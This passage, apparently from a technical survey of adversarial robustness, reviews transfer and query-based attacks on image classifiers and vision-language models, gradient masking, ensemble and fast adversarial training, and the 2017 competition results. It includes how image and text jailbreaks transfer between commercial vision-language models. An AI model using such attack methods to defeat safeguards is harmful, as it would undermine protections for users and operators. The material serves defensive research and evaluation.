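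The momentum method won both attack contests at a 2017 competition, but it was less successful against networks trained on attacks from other networks as well as their own. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled three such networks on only 8% to 15% of images. Examples made using six networks, including others trained this way, fooled them on 23% to 40%.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced a third remedy, varied inputs. Before each gradient calculation, the attack randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. The adversarial change therefore has to work on many versions of the image, just as random crops and shifts in ordinary training discourage a network from memorising exact pixels. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that resizing helps some transfer attacks and hurts others, so a test that always uses it may underestimate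 the danger from transfer attacks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. These are some of their results for examples made on ResNet-50 at ε = 16, with the share of images that each target misclassified:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
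|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Multi-step FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| With momentum and resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The first two rows repeat the 2016 pattern, in which extra steps reduce transfer. The remaining rows show how much attackers have since improved transfer. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, calculates gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. It fooled the vision transformer on nine images in ten, even though that network's design is very different from ResNet-50's. So weak transfer between ordinary networks was mostly due to the attacks available in 2016.

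Much of the 40% for the adversarially trained network is probably ordinary error. The network's figures hardly change from the first attack to the fourth, and the measure counts every altered image that the target gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without an attack.

### Leaked, released and copied models

A model has no indirect robustness against an attacker who has its weights. Anyone can download the adversarially trained Inception v3 of 2016 from timm and attack it directly. Tramèr and colleagues released their model after the first round of the 2017 competition, and from then on their opponents could use white-box attacks on it.

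The defender can reply that many companies keep their weights secret and offer only a remote service. The premise then holds as long as the weights stay secret. A theft or leak would end the protection for every copy of the model at once, but it would not affect direct robustness.

Many current models are open from the start. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD directly on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly released vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The attacks therefore didn't need to transfer from another network. The altered images made both models less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when larger changes to the images were allowed.

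An attacker may also have a model similar to the secret one. In the 2016 tests, 46% of multi-step FGSM examples from one copy of Inception v3 transferred to the other copy, but only 33% transferred to Inception v4. But a similar design does not always help the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified 18% of the examples made on ResNet-152 and 17% of those made on VGG-16, which has a quite different design.

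Shared weights seem to matter more for transfer than a shared design. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found very little transfer overall, but it reports partial transfer between models that started from identical weights and then differed in training data or training time. If a company adapts a public model and keeps the result secret, adversarial examples made on the public version may therefore still work against it.

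If no related network is available, the attacker can train a substitute on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues, whose own attack made no queries, considered this impractical for a data set as large as ImageNet because it would take an enormous number of queries.

### Repeated attempts and queries

A low transfer rate protects less if the attacker can try again. Suppose each example has a 13% chance of fooling the target and the attacker makes ten. If the outcomes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. At the 46% transfer rate of multi-step FGSM, three attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one success.

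Real attempts are correlated, because ten examples made from the same photograph on the same source network depend on the same peculiarities of both. If the target recognises that photograph by a wide margin, or if the attack keeps exploiting the same weakness in the source network, all ten are likely to fail together. In the extreme case, examples made from 13% of photographs always transfer and the rest never do, so ten attempts succeed no more often than one. The true figure for ten attempts probably lies between 13% and the 75% expected if the attempts were independent.

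The attacker can bring it closer to 75% by using different source networks and different photographs. This is easy for someone who wants to get any one of a hundred banned pictures past a filter, but harder for someone who needs one particular picture to be misread on the first attempt.

An attacker who can query the target does not need transfer. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, changes a randomly placed square of pixels, sends the image to the target, and keeps the change only if the target's scores move towards a wrong answer. Repeating this many times builds an adversarial example without any gradient or source network. Some services return only a label, which is enough for attacks such as SignFlip. These randomly alter an image that the target already gets wrong and keep the alterations that preserve the error.

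Other attacks combine queries with transfer. BASES makes an example on several source networks, sends it to the target, and uses the target's output to reweight the sources for the next attempt. TREMBA first trains a network to produce attacks, then uses queries to search among its outputs.

A defender can limit the number of queries or make the answers less informative. Djilani and colleagues review several such defences, which add noise to the input, distort the scores or randomise the network's internal values. In one study they describe, ordinary image preprocessing that the attacker didn't know about made query-based attacks about seven times less effective, but attacks designed for the preprocessing easily overcame it. The remaining obstacle is the number of queries, which depends on how the service is run as well as on the network.

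### Transfer to robust classifiers

Djilani and colleagues ran a version of the test missing in 2016. They used transfer and query-based attacks on nine ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, all with some robustness to white-box attacks. The source networks were ordinary ones, and the budget was ε = 4, a quarter of that in the 2016 transfer tests. The success rates below are the share of images on which an attack changed the classifier's answer. The ResNet-50 had standard adversarial training. Swin-L, a much larger vision transformer, had adversarial training with extensive pre-training and data augmentation.

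| Attack | Access to the target | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Multi-step FGSM with momentum | None | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| With momentum and resizing | None | 2.20% | 0.85% |
| LGV | None | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | Queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | Queries | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| SignFlip | Queries | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | Queries | 16.05% | 8.65% |

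LGV keeps training the source network at a high learning rate to produce many slightly different versions of it, then attacks them in random order. It succeeded on 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 3% against the adversarially trained one.

AutoAttack's result shows that at least 44% of images can be changed within the budget to fool the robust ResNet-50. Attackers who relied on transfer alone found such changes for fewer than 3%. The difference is indirect robustness in the sense of Kurakin and colleagues, but here it adds to direct robustness instead of replacing it. Square Attack finds some of the inputs that transfer misses by using queries.

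The protection weakens if the attacker also uses a robust source network. After Djilani and colleagues added robust networks to the sources for BASES, its success against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Across attacks and robust targets, the average gain was about 6 percentage points. But against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust sources lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points. Robust networks' gradients resembled each other more than they resembled those of ordinary networks, even when the designs were very different. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing or correctly guessing how the defender trained the target.

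Djilani and colleagues also found that one defence's white-box score was a poor guide to its resistance to transfer attacks. The defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, ranked second among the nine classifiers against AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled classifiers with only standard adversarial training, which ranked much lower against AutoAttack. This is probably because its ordinary component shares weaknesses with the attacker's ordinary source networks.

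In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that examples made on adversarially trained networks generally transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the 35-point loss against the ordinary ResNet-50. The strength of the training may explain part of the difference. Djilani and colleagues used extremely robust sources, and they point to earlier work in which networks trained on only mild attacks made good sources. Both studies imply that a defender who publishes a robust model may help people attack other models.

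There are also exceptions at larger budgets. At ε = 16, Djilani and colleagues found that Square Attack, SignFlip and TREMBA each succeeded on more than 20% of images against a network with standard adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used the same budget to test nine targeted attacks, which try to make the network give a particular wrong label. A network's ordinary errors rarely match the chosen label, so they add little to the measured success rate. Eight of the attacks made the adversarially trained network give the chosen label on at most 0.2% of images, but the ninth, OPS, did so on 45.2%. Tests of only the other eight would have made the network look almost immune to transferred targeted attacks.

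### Transfer between vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models have transferred in some studies and not in others, and the attacker's aim seems to account for much of the difference. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* examined jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The researchers optimised images to work across many requests and tested them on more than 40 models. The images rarely worked on models other than those used to make them.

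*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why image attacks can fail to transfer between vision-language models. Each model converts an image into internal values before its language component processes it, and different models do this differently. An image attack therefore acts like a change to one model's internal values, and that change may have no meaning in another model. Text, however, is a form of input all the models share. In tests on 16 vision-language models, text jailbreaks did transfer, apparently more strongly between models built on the same language model. Sharing the same image component made little or no visible difference. A model that seems safe from transferred image attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to transferred text attacks.

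Adversarial images transfer better when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe them. *ADVEDM* (2025) altered 100 photographs at ε = 16, using four public image encoders as sources, and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Its two attacks succeeded about 20% and 30% less often than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target, but they remained effective. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports stronger transfer from ALBEF, a small public model that matches images with text. Its attack spoiled captions 67.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o, compared with 52.7% and 58.7% for an earlier attack. The paper counts an attack as successful when a score for how well the caption matches the image falls below a reference level, which is much easier to achieve than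 making a model obey a forbidden request. These commercial models are about two years old, so the results may not hold for their successors.

Transfer varies widely even among small models that do the same task. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested models that match images with captions. Adversarial examples made on one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, succeeded against another version 84% of the time when it searched for captions and 85% when it searched for images. Against ALBEF, the same attack succeeded 32% of the time for captions and 50% for images. Examples could also transfer more easily from one model to another than in the opposite direction.

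Better attacks are also raising the low transfer rates. In one test with ALBEF, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) increased the success rate in caption search from 43% for the best earlier attack to 57%. In a test with a version of CLIP, it raised the rate from 15% to 26%. A defender who measures weak transfer from one source with one attack learns little about other combinations of source and attack, and the attacker can choose among them.

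## Why one-step training misled its own tests, and training on other networks' attacks

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, ran a test that the 2016 study lacked. They attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 with one-step examples made on other networks. The network misclassified more of these examples than one-step examples made with its own gradients. This was suspicious because an attacker who can read the weights can use every method available to one who cannot, so they should never do worse. They traced the anomaly to the training objective.

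### Two ways to satisfy the objective

One-step training replaces the worst case in the adversarial training objective with the result of a single gradient step:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x_adv(θ), y)

The weights θ appear twice because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and which altered image the attack produces. Training can lower this loss by making the network robust to every change within the budget. It can also lower the loss by bending the loss surface near each training image so that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless change.

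An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difference. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel by up to 8, and three networks have these losses:

| Change to the pixel | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.90 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Robust network | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Masked network | 2.90 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

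A one-step attack uses the slope of the loss at 0 to choose a direction, then moves the full 8 in the direction that slopes uphill. On the ordinary network it moves left and reaches a loss of 2.90, where the correct label gets a probability of about 6%. On the robust network it also moves left, but the loss there is only 0.18. The masked network is as weak as the ordinary one at −8, but a small dip at −1 and a small bump at +1 reverse the slope at 0. The attack therefore moves right and reaches a loss of 0.10, so one-step training scores the masked network as the best of the three.

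Tramèr and colleagues called this solution a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. It differs from label leaking, since the attack used to train this network did not involve the true label. One-step examples made on the network were also weak against undefended networks, so it had not merely learned to recognise one kind of attack. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of these examples, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3.

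### Measuring the masking

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much the one-step attack had deteriorated by comparing the loss it reached with the loss a multi-step attack reached on the same 1,000 images. They used the multi-step result as a stand-in for the true maximum, which is unknown. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the multi-step loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The two attacks' directions also became less similar, with average cosine similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger on average after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the one-step attack weakened because the steep slope near the images was misleading, not because the loss surface was flat.

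They then ran two simple tests that need no estimate of the maximum. One uses examples transferred from other networks. The other adds a random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · r

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x′, y_LL))

Here r is a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, and y_LL is the least likely label. With ε = 16 and α = 8, the random step and the gradient step each use half the budget. In the one-pixel example with a budget of 8, the attack would start at −4 or +4. From −4, following the slope on the masked network takes it to −8, where the loss is 2.90, but from +4 it returns to 0. The attack therefore succeeds on half its attempts, while the plain one-step attack never succeeds.

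These are the error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. Inception-ResNet v2 is a larger network that Tramèr and colleagues trained by the 2016 procedure:

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
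| Random step, then own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two steps, own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Without any attack, both versions of Inception v3 misclassify 22.0% of images. One-step examples made with the adversarially trained network's own gradient added fewer than 5 points to its error rate, while those made on Inception v4 added about 14. One-step attacks can therefore fool the trained network too, if the examples come from another network. An attacker without the trained network's weights could use such examples, which transferred better than multi-step ones at the time. One-step training still helped somewhat against this attacker, since the ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of the same Inception v4 examples.

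The random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, a larger increase than a second gradient step caused. The network's gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. Two gradient steps were still the stronger attack on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, however.

The random step is mainly useful for testing one's own network, because it made examples transfer less well. It also did not fix one-step training. On MNIST, a network trained on these randomised examples classified more than 90% of them correctly, but only 18% of examples from 20 steps of PGD.

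### Warning signs in other defences

Masking was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) covers nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, seven of which depended on masking. In these seven, the masking came from the defence's design. Some included an operation with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used chains of computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

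They also listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

The 2016 network showed the second sign in the transfer test. It had already shown the fifth, since its accuracy under the one-step attack rose slightly as the attack's budget increased. But it did not show the first, because multi-step attacks had nearly always fooled it. Other researchers began to treat showing none of the five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued against this because the signs do not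 cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they proposed the signs.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution exists because the network in training controls the attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took many of the attacks from networks whose weights no longer change. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Take a few networks that have already had ordinary training, and freeze their weights.
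2. For each batch, choose at random either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Replace half the images in the batch with one-step examples made on the chosen network.
4. Update the weights of the network in training on the mixed batch.

One version of Inception v3 trained on attacks from two frozen networks, an Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and on attacks from its own gradients, which made up a third of the total. A second version added a frozen Inception-ResNet v2 as a source, which cut that share to a quarter. An Inception-ResNet v2 trained in the same way had an Inception v3 and another Inception-ResNet v2 as sources.

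In the one-pixel example, the attack from a frozen ordinary network always lands at −8, whatever the slope of the network in training. At −8 the masked network has a loss of 2.90 and the robust one 0.18, so bending the slope no longer keeps the training loss low. The network has to classify the altered image correctly, but only at the points where the frozen networks' attacks land, and in a real image those points are a tiny part of what the budget allows.

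The extra networks add little computation per batch, because a frozen network's gradients never change and the trainer can compute them once for the whole training set. Tramèr and colleagues did not precompute them, and had to halve the batch on each machine to fit all the networks in memory. Their Inception v3 networks needed about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

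Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect protection against unfamiliar attackers. If a network resists the frozen sources' attacks, its error on a new black-box attack has an upper bound that grows with the difference between the new attack and the old ones. The difference counts as small when the old and new attacks rank networks similarly by robustness. The theorem doesn't guarantee protection against an attack that exposes different weaknesses, and they relied on experiments to test how far the protection extended on ImageNet.

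### Results on ImageNet

For those experiments they made attacks on three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. They used five attack methods, including PGD, on each network and on all three together. The last column below gives the error rate under the most successful of the resulting 20 transferred attacks at ε = 16:

| Network | Training | Clean | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
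|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
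| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with one-step training, ensemble training reduced error under the worst transferred attack by about 7 percentage points and raised clean error by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third frozen source network hardly helped Inception v3 against transferred attacks and made it much weaker against one-step attacks computed on itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and that variety among those networks added little.

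The gradients also became more informative. In the Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack produced 13% and 18% of the multi-step attack's loss, up from 7% after one-step training. Two gradient steps were now a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected.

Although the networks showed less masking, they were still not robust to an attacker with the weights, and their error rates under white-box multi-step attacks remained about as high as those of the 2016 network. Tramèr and colleagues replied that such attacks matter to a black-box defender only if they transfer reliably. In their tests, the most successful transferred attack was FGSM, and attacking all three outside networks together brought no improvement. Their case for the defence so still depended on the 2016 premise that multi-step examples seldom transfer. Momentum attacks soon weakened that premise.

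### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public contest soon tested the defence against attackers its designers had not chosen. Google Brain organised it for the machine-learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted programs in three tracks, and the final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

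The organisers collected new photographs with ImageNet labels and kept 5,000 of them secret for the final. They divided the images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Every attack had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences. The organisers then ran every defence on the output of every attack. A defence's score was the share of images it classified correctly, averaged over all the attacks. An untargeted attack's score was the share of images it caused the defences to misclassify.

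Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 was one of the organisers' baselines. It came first of 70 in the first development round with a score of 95.3%, close to its 97.9% on the unaltered images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy. After its release, it fell to 56th in the final with 77.3%, and the most successful attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

Attackers had gained the weights and improved their methods in the meantime, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defence track, ran a more revealing test at ε = 16. The released network misclassified 24% of examples made on seven ordinary networks, but 94% of those made on four adversarially trained networks, including itself. An attacker therefore needed the weights to find most of the inputs that fooled it. Ensemble adversarial training had given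 the network indirect robustness but very little direct robustness.

An attacker without the target's weights could still do well by using a network trained in the same way. Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both attack tracks, used seven source networks, including the released one. He held back the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 for testing, and his examples fooled them on 63% and 58% of images.

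Several leading defences built on the released network. The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the network, which raised the score to 92.4%. Another team, which randomly perturbed the images beforehand, came 24th, but no attack reduced its accuracy below 53.6%, the highest worst-case accuracy in the contest.

The winning team, from Tsinghua University, trained a separate network to remove adversarial changes before classification. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) explain that even a small adversarial change left in the image can grow as it passes through the classifier's layers. They therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal values or outputs match those for the clean image, rather than to match its pixels. Like Tramèr and colleagues,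 they trained on attacks made in advance against fixed networks. The denoiser scored 95.3% on average, but only 11.8% against the most successful attack.

Liao and colleagues had noted that the attacks they called white-box did not account for the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4. Athalye and colleagues also broke a defense that randomly resizes and pads the input to an Inception v3. By averaging gradients over many random choices, they reduced accuracy from the 32.8% the defense's designers had reported under their strongest attack to 0% at ε = 8.

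A contest has an advantage over a laboratory test because the people attacking a defence want it to fail. But no attacker in this contest could query a final defence or revise an attack after seeing it, so the scores measure resistance only to programs written by October 2017. Averaging also raises a defence's score for beating weak attacks. Plain FGSM, which fooled the defences on only 35% of images, ranked 44th of the 91 untargeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems might reach reasonable black-box robustness. Athalye and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.

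### Later attacks and a successor

Attackers without access to the weights have since defeated these defences. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), adversarial examples made on four ordinary networks fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), examples made using only Inception v3 and Inception v4 fooled the three ensemble-trained networks on 82.5% to 90% of images.

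In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the contest-winning denoiser's excellent result against an older attack was almost no guide to its result against a newer one. When they made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 at ε = 16, plain multi-step FGSM fooled the denoiser on 5.9% of images, and the newer attack, GRA, fooled it on 73.6%. The same change of attack raised the error rate of their adversarially trained network only from 39.7% to 49.7%.

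Researchers now use the ensemble-trained networks mainly as targets for testing new transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) still lists them among its "defense models". Djilani and colleagues object that success against such weak defences is weak evidence of how well an attack would work against modern robust classifiers. Multi-step adversarial training has replaced ensemble adversarial training for direct robustness.

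In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) also train on other networks' attacks, but to defend only against transfer attacks. They assume that the attacker runs a known attack on a public network and sends the result to a secret model. They train the secret model on attacks from three or four public networks, chosen to cover different kinds of training, and usually pick one combination of source and attack at random for each update. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, they don't use the model's own gradients to make attacks.

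A small experiment shows why one model should train on attacks from several networks. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four defenders, each against attacks from a different one of four public networks. When the defender and the attacker both chose optimally among their options, average accuracy was 73%. A single model trained against attacks from all four networks scored between 90% and 96% against each.

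On ImageNet, PubDef kept about 62% accuracy under the worst combination of 24 public networks and 11 attack algorithms, compared with 36% for the best white-box adversarially trained model of the same design. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.6%, against 63.0% for that model and 80.4% for an undefended one. These figures assume an attacker who cannot see the model's weights, train their own network or send the many queries that a query-based attack needs.

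## What a training run costs when every step includes an attack

Adversarial training has to run the attacks again for every batch unless they come from frozen networks, and this is the main source of its extra computation. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways to reduce that computation, but some have reintroduced gradient masking.

### Counting the passes

A convenient unit of cost is one forward and one backward pass through the network for one image. Ordinary training uses one unit per image, so a batch of m images costs m units. Suppose the program first attacks k of those images with K gradient steps each. Each step costs one unit, so the attack adds kK units, and the weight update on the mixed batch costs m units as before. Relative to ordinary training, the work is:

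(m + kK) / m

| Recipe | m | k | K | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ImageNet recipe, one step | 32 | 16 | 1 | 48/32 = 1.5 |
| Same recipe, 20 steps | 32 | 16 | 20 | 352/32 = 11 |
| Every image attacked, 10 steps | 32 | 32 | 10 | 352/32 = 11 |

The last two recipes need the same amount of compute because both take 320 attack steps per batch. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps at ε = 16. At ε = 8 their rule gives 10 steps, which lowers the compute for a batch with half its examples attacked to 6 times that of ordinary training.

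Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that Kannan and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 10 attack steps, using 11 times the computation of ordinary training, on 53 GPUs (the processors used for most neural-network training). Cihang Xie and colleagues used 30 steps, with 31 times the computation, on 128 GPUs. More machines can split up the images in a batch, but they can't run the steps of one attack in parallel, because each step starts where the last one ended.

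The formula leaves out larger networks, longer training and more data, all of which multiply the computation needed. With the same method, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 2.4 times as long to train a 152-layer ResNet as a 50-layer one. At that ratio, training the larger network with a 10-step attack on every image takes about 26 times as long as ordinary training of the smaller one. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, note that leading robust models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. Researchers who trained on a billion images split the run into two stages to keep the computation manageable.

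Memory is less of a problem, since the program can discard the intermediate values of one attack step before it starts the next. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, peak memory was about 1.4 GB for both one-step and multi-step training. Some methods use more memory to save time. One that starts each attack from information gathered in earlier attacks needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 4.5 GB for PGD training.

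### One backward pass for two purposes

A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers, producing the gradient for each layer's weights on the way. If it continues to the input, it also produces the gradient for the pixels, at little extra cost. PGD training uses each pass for only one of these. Shafahi and colleagues used both gradients from every pass, in a method they called "free" adversarial training:

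1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradients.
3. Move δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, using the pixel gradients from the same pass, and clip it to the budget.
4. Do this r times in a row on the same batch, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

Without the repetition in the last step, each image would get only one attack step per visit. To keep the total compute unchanged, the trainer divides the number of passes through the data by r. With r = 8, a run that uses as much compute as 200 ordinary passes visits each image only 25 times, with eight updates per visit.

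On CIFAR-10, ordinary training of a wide ResNet took 780 minutes, free training with r = 8 took 785 minutes, and seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes. Against a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8, accuracy was 46.8% after free training and 45.8% after PGD training. On clean images, accuracy was 86.0% after free training and 87.3% after PGD training, compared with 95.0% after ordinary training.

Free training also made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. With each batch repeated four times (r = 4), the network was 43.4% accurate under 50 steps of PGD at ε = 2, compared with 0.05% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This ε is an eighth of the largest one in the 2016 study, and clean accuracy still fell from 76.0% to 64.4%. Raising r to 8 lowered clean accuracy to 58.1% and robust accuracy to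 40.0%.

On ImageNet at ε = 4, a ResNet-50 reached 31.9% robust accuracy with free training and 36.4% with two-step PGD training, which took about 3.5 times as long. Awad and colleagues still chose free training in 2025 for the robust networks in their transfer experiments.

### One step from a random start

Each attack step in free training is a full-size FGSM step, yet the resulting networks resist PGD, while networks trained on plain FGSM do not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference, because free training begins each attack from an earlier perturbation instead of the unaltered image. They went back to one attack step per update and changed only where it starts:

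δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), from −ε to ε )

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a network had 0% accuracy under PGD when the attack used in training started from a zero perturbation. With a random start, accuracy was 44.0% at a step size of α = 8, 46.1% at α = 10, and 0% at α = 16.

Tramèr and colleagues used a random step that moved every pixel by exactly half the budget, but this did not fix one-step training. Wong and colleagues trained ten networks this way on MNIST, and robust accuracy averaged 35% and varied enormously between runs. When they used their own version instead, it averaged 86% and hardly varied.

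One-step training had produced masking before, so high accuracy under PGD could have been another case of it. To check, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks small enough for a solver to determine exactly which images would be classified correctly under every permitted change. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, 96.8% of images passed after the new one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver was too slow for larger changes or larger data sets.

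With every image attacked once, the formula gives a cost of 2. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 13.1 seconds with free training (whose passes cost about the same as ordinary ones), 25.4 seconds with the new method and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD. The ratios are 1.9 and 8.0, where the formula predicts 2 and 8. These are the total times needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti:

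| Method | Passes through the data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps, original code | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 674 |
| PGD, seven steps, with general speed-ups | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, with general speed-ups | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start, with general speed-ups | 15 | 6.3 |

The general speed-ups, taken from a contest in fast ordinary training, were half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises once and then falls, so that training finishes in far fewer passes. The network was also narrower than the one in the original code. Together, these changes cut PGD training from 83 hours to less than 18 minutes. Replacing seven attack steps with one reduced the time by a further factor of 2.8, to about six minutes, so most of the reduction came from the general changes rather than the faster attack.

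On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12.1 hours on four of the same GPUs. It reached 43.4% robust accuracy at ε = 2, matching free training, which took 52.2 hours on their machine. Its clean accuracy was 60.9%, 3.5 points lower than with free training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks in the runs that ended at 0% had first become moderately robust. Within a pass or two through the data, they lost all their resistance to multi-step attacks but still resisted the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. In effect, the network suddenly switches from the robust solution of the one-step objective to the masked one. They could save part of the robustness by testing each pass with a short PGD attack and stopping before the drop, but these networks classified only about 71% of clean images correctly, compared with about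 85% for successful runs.

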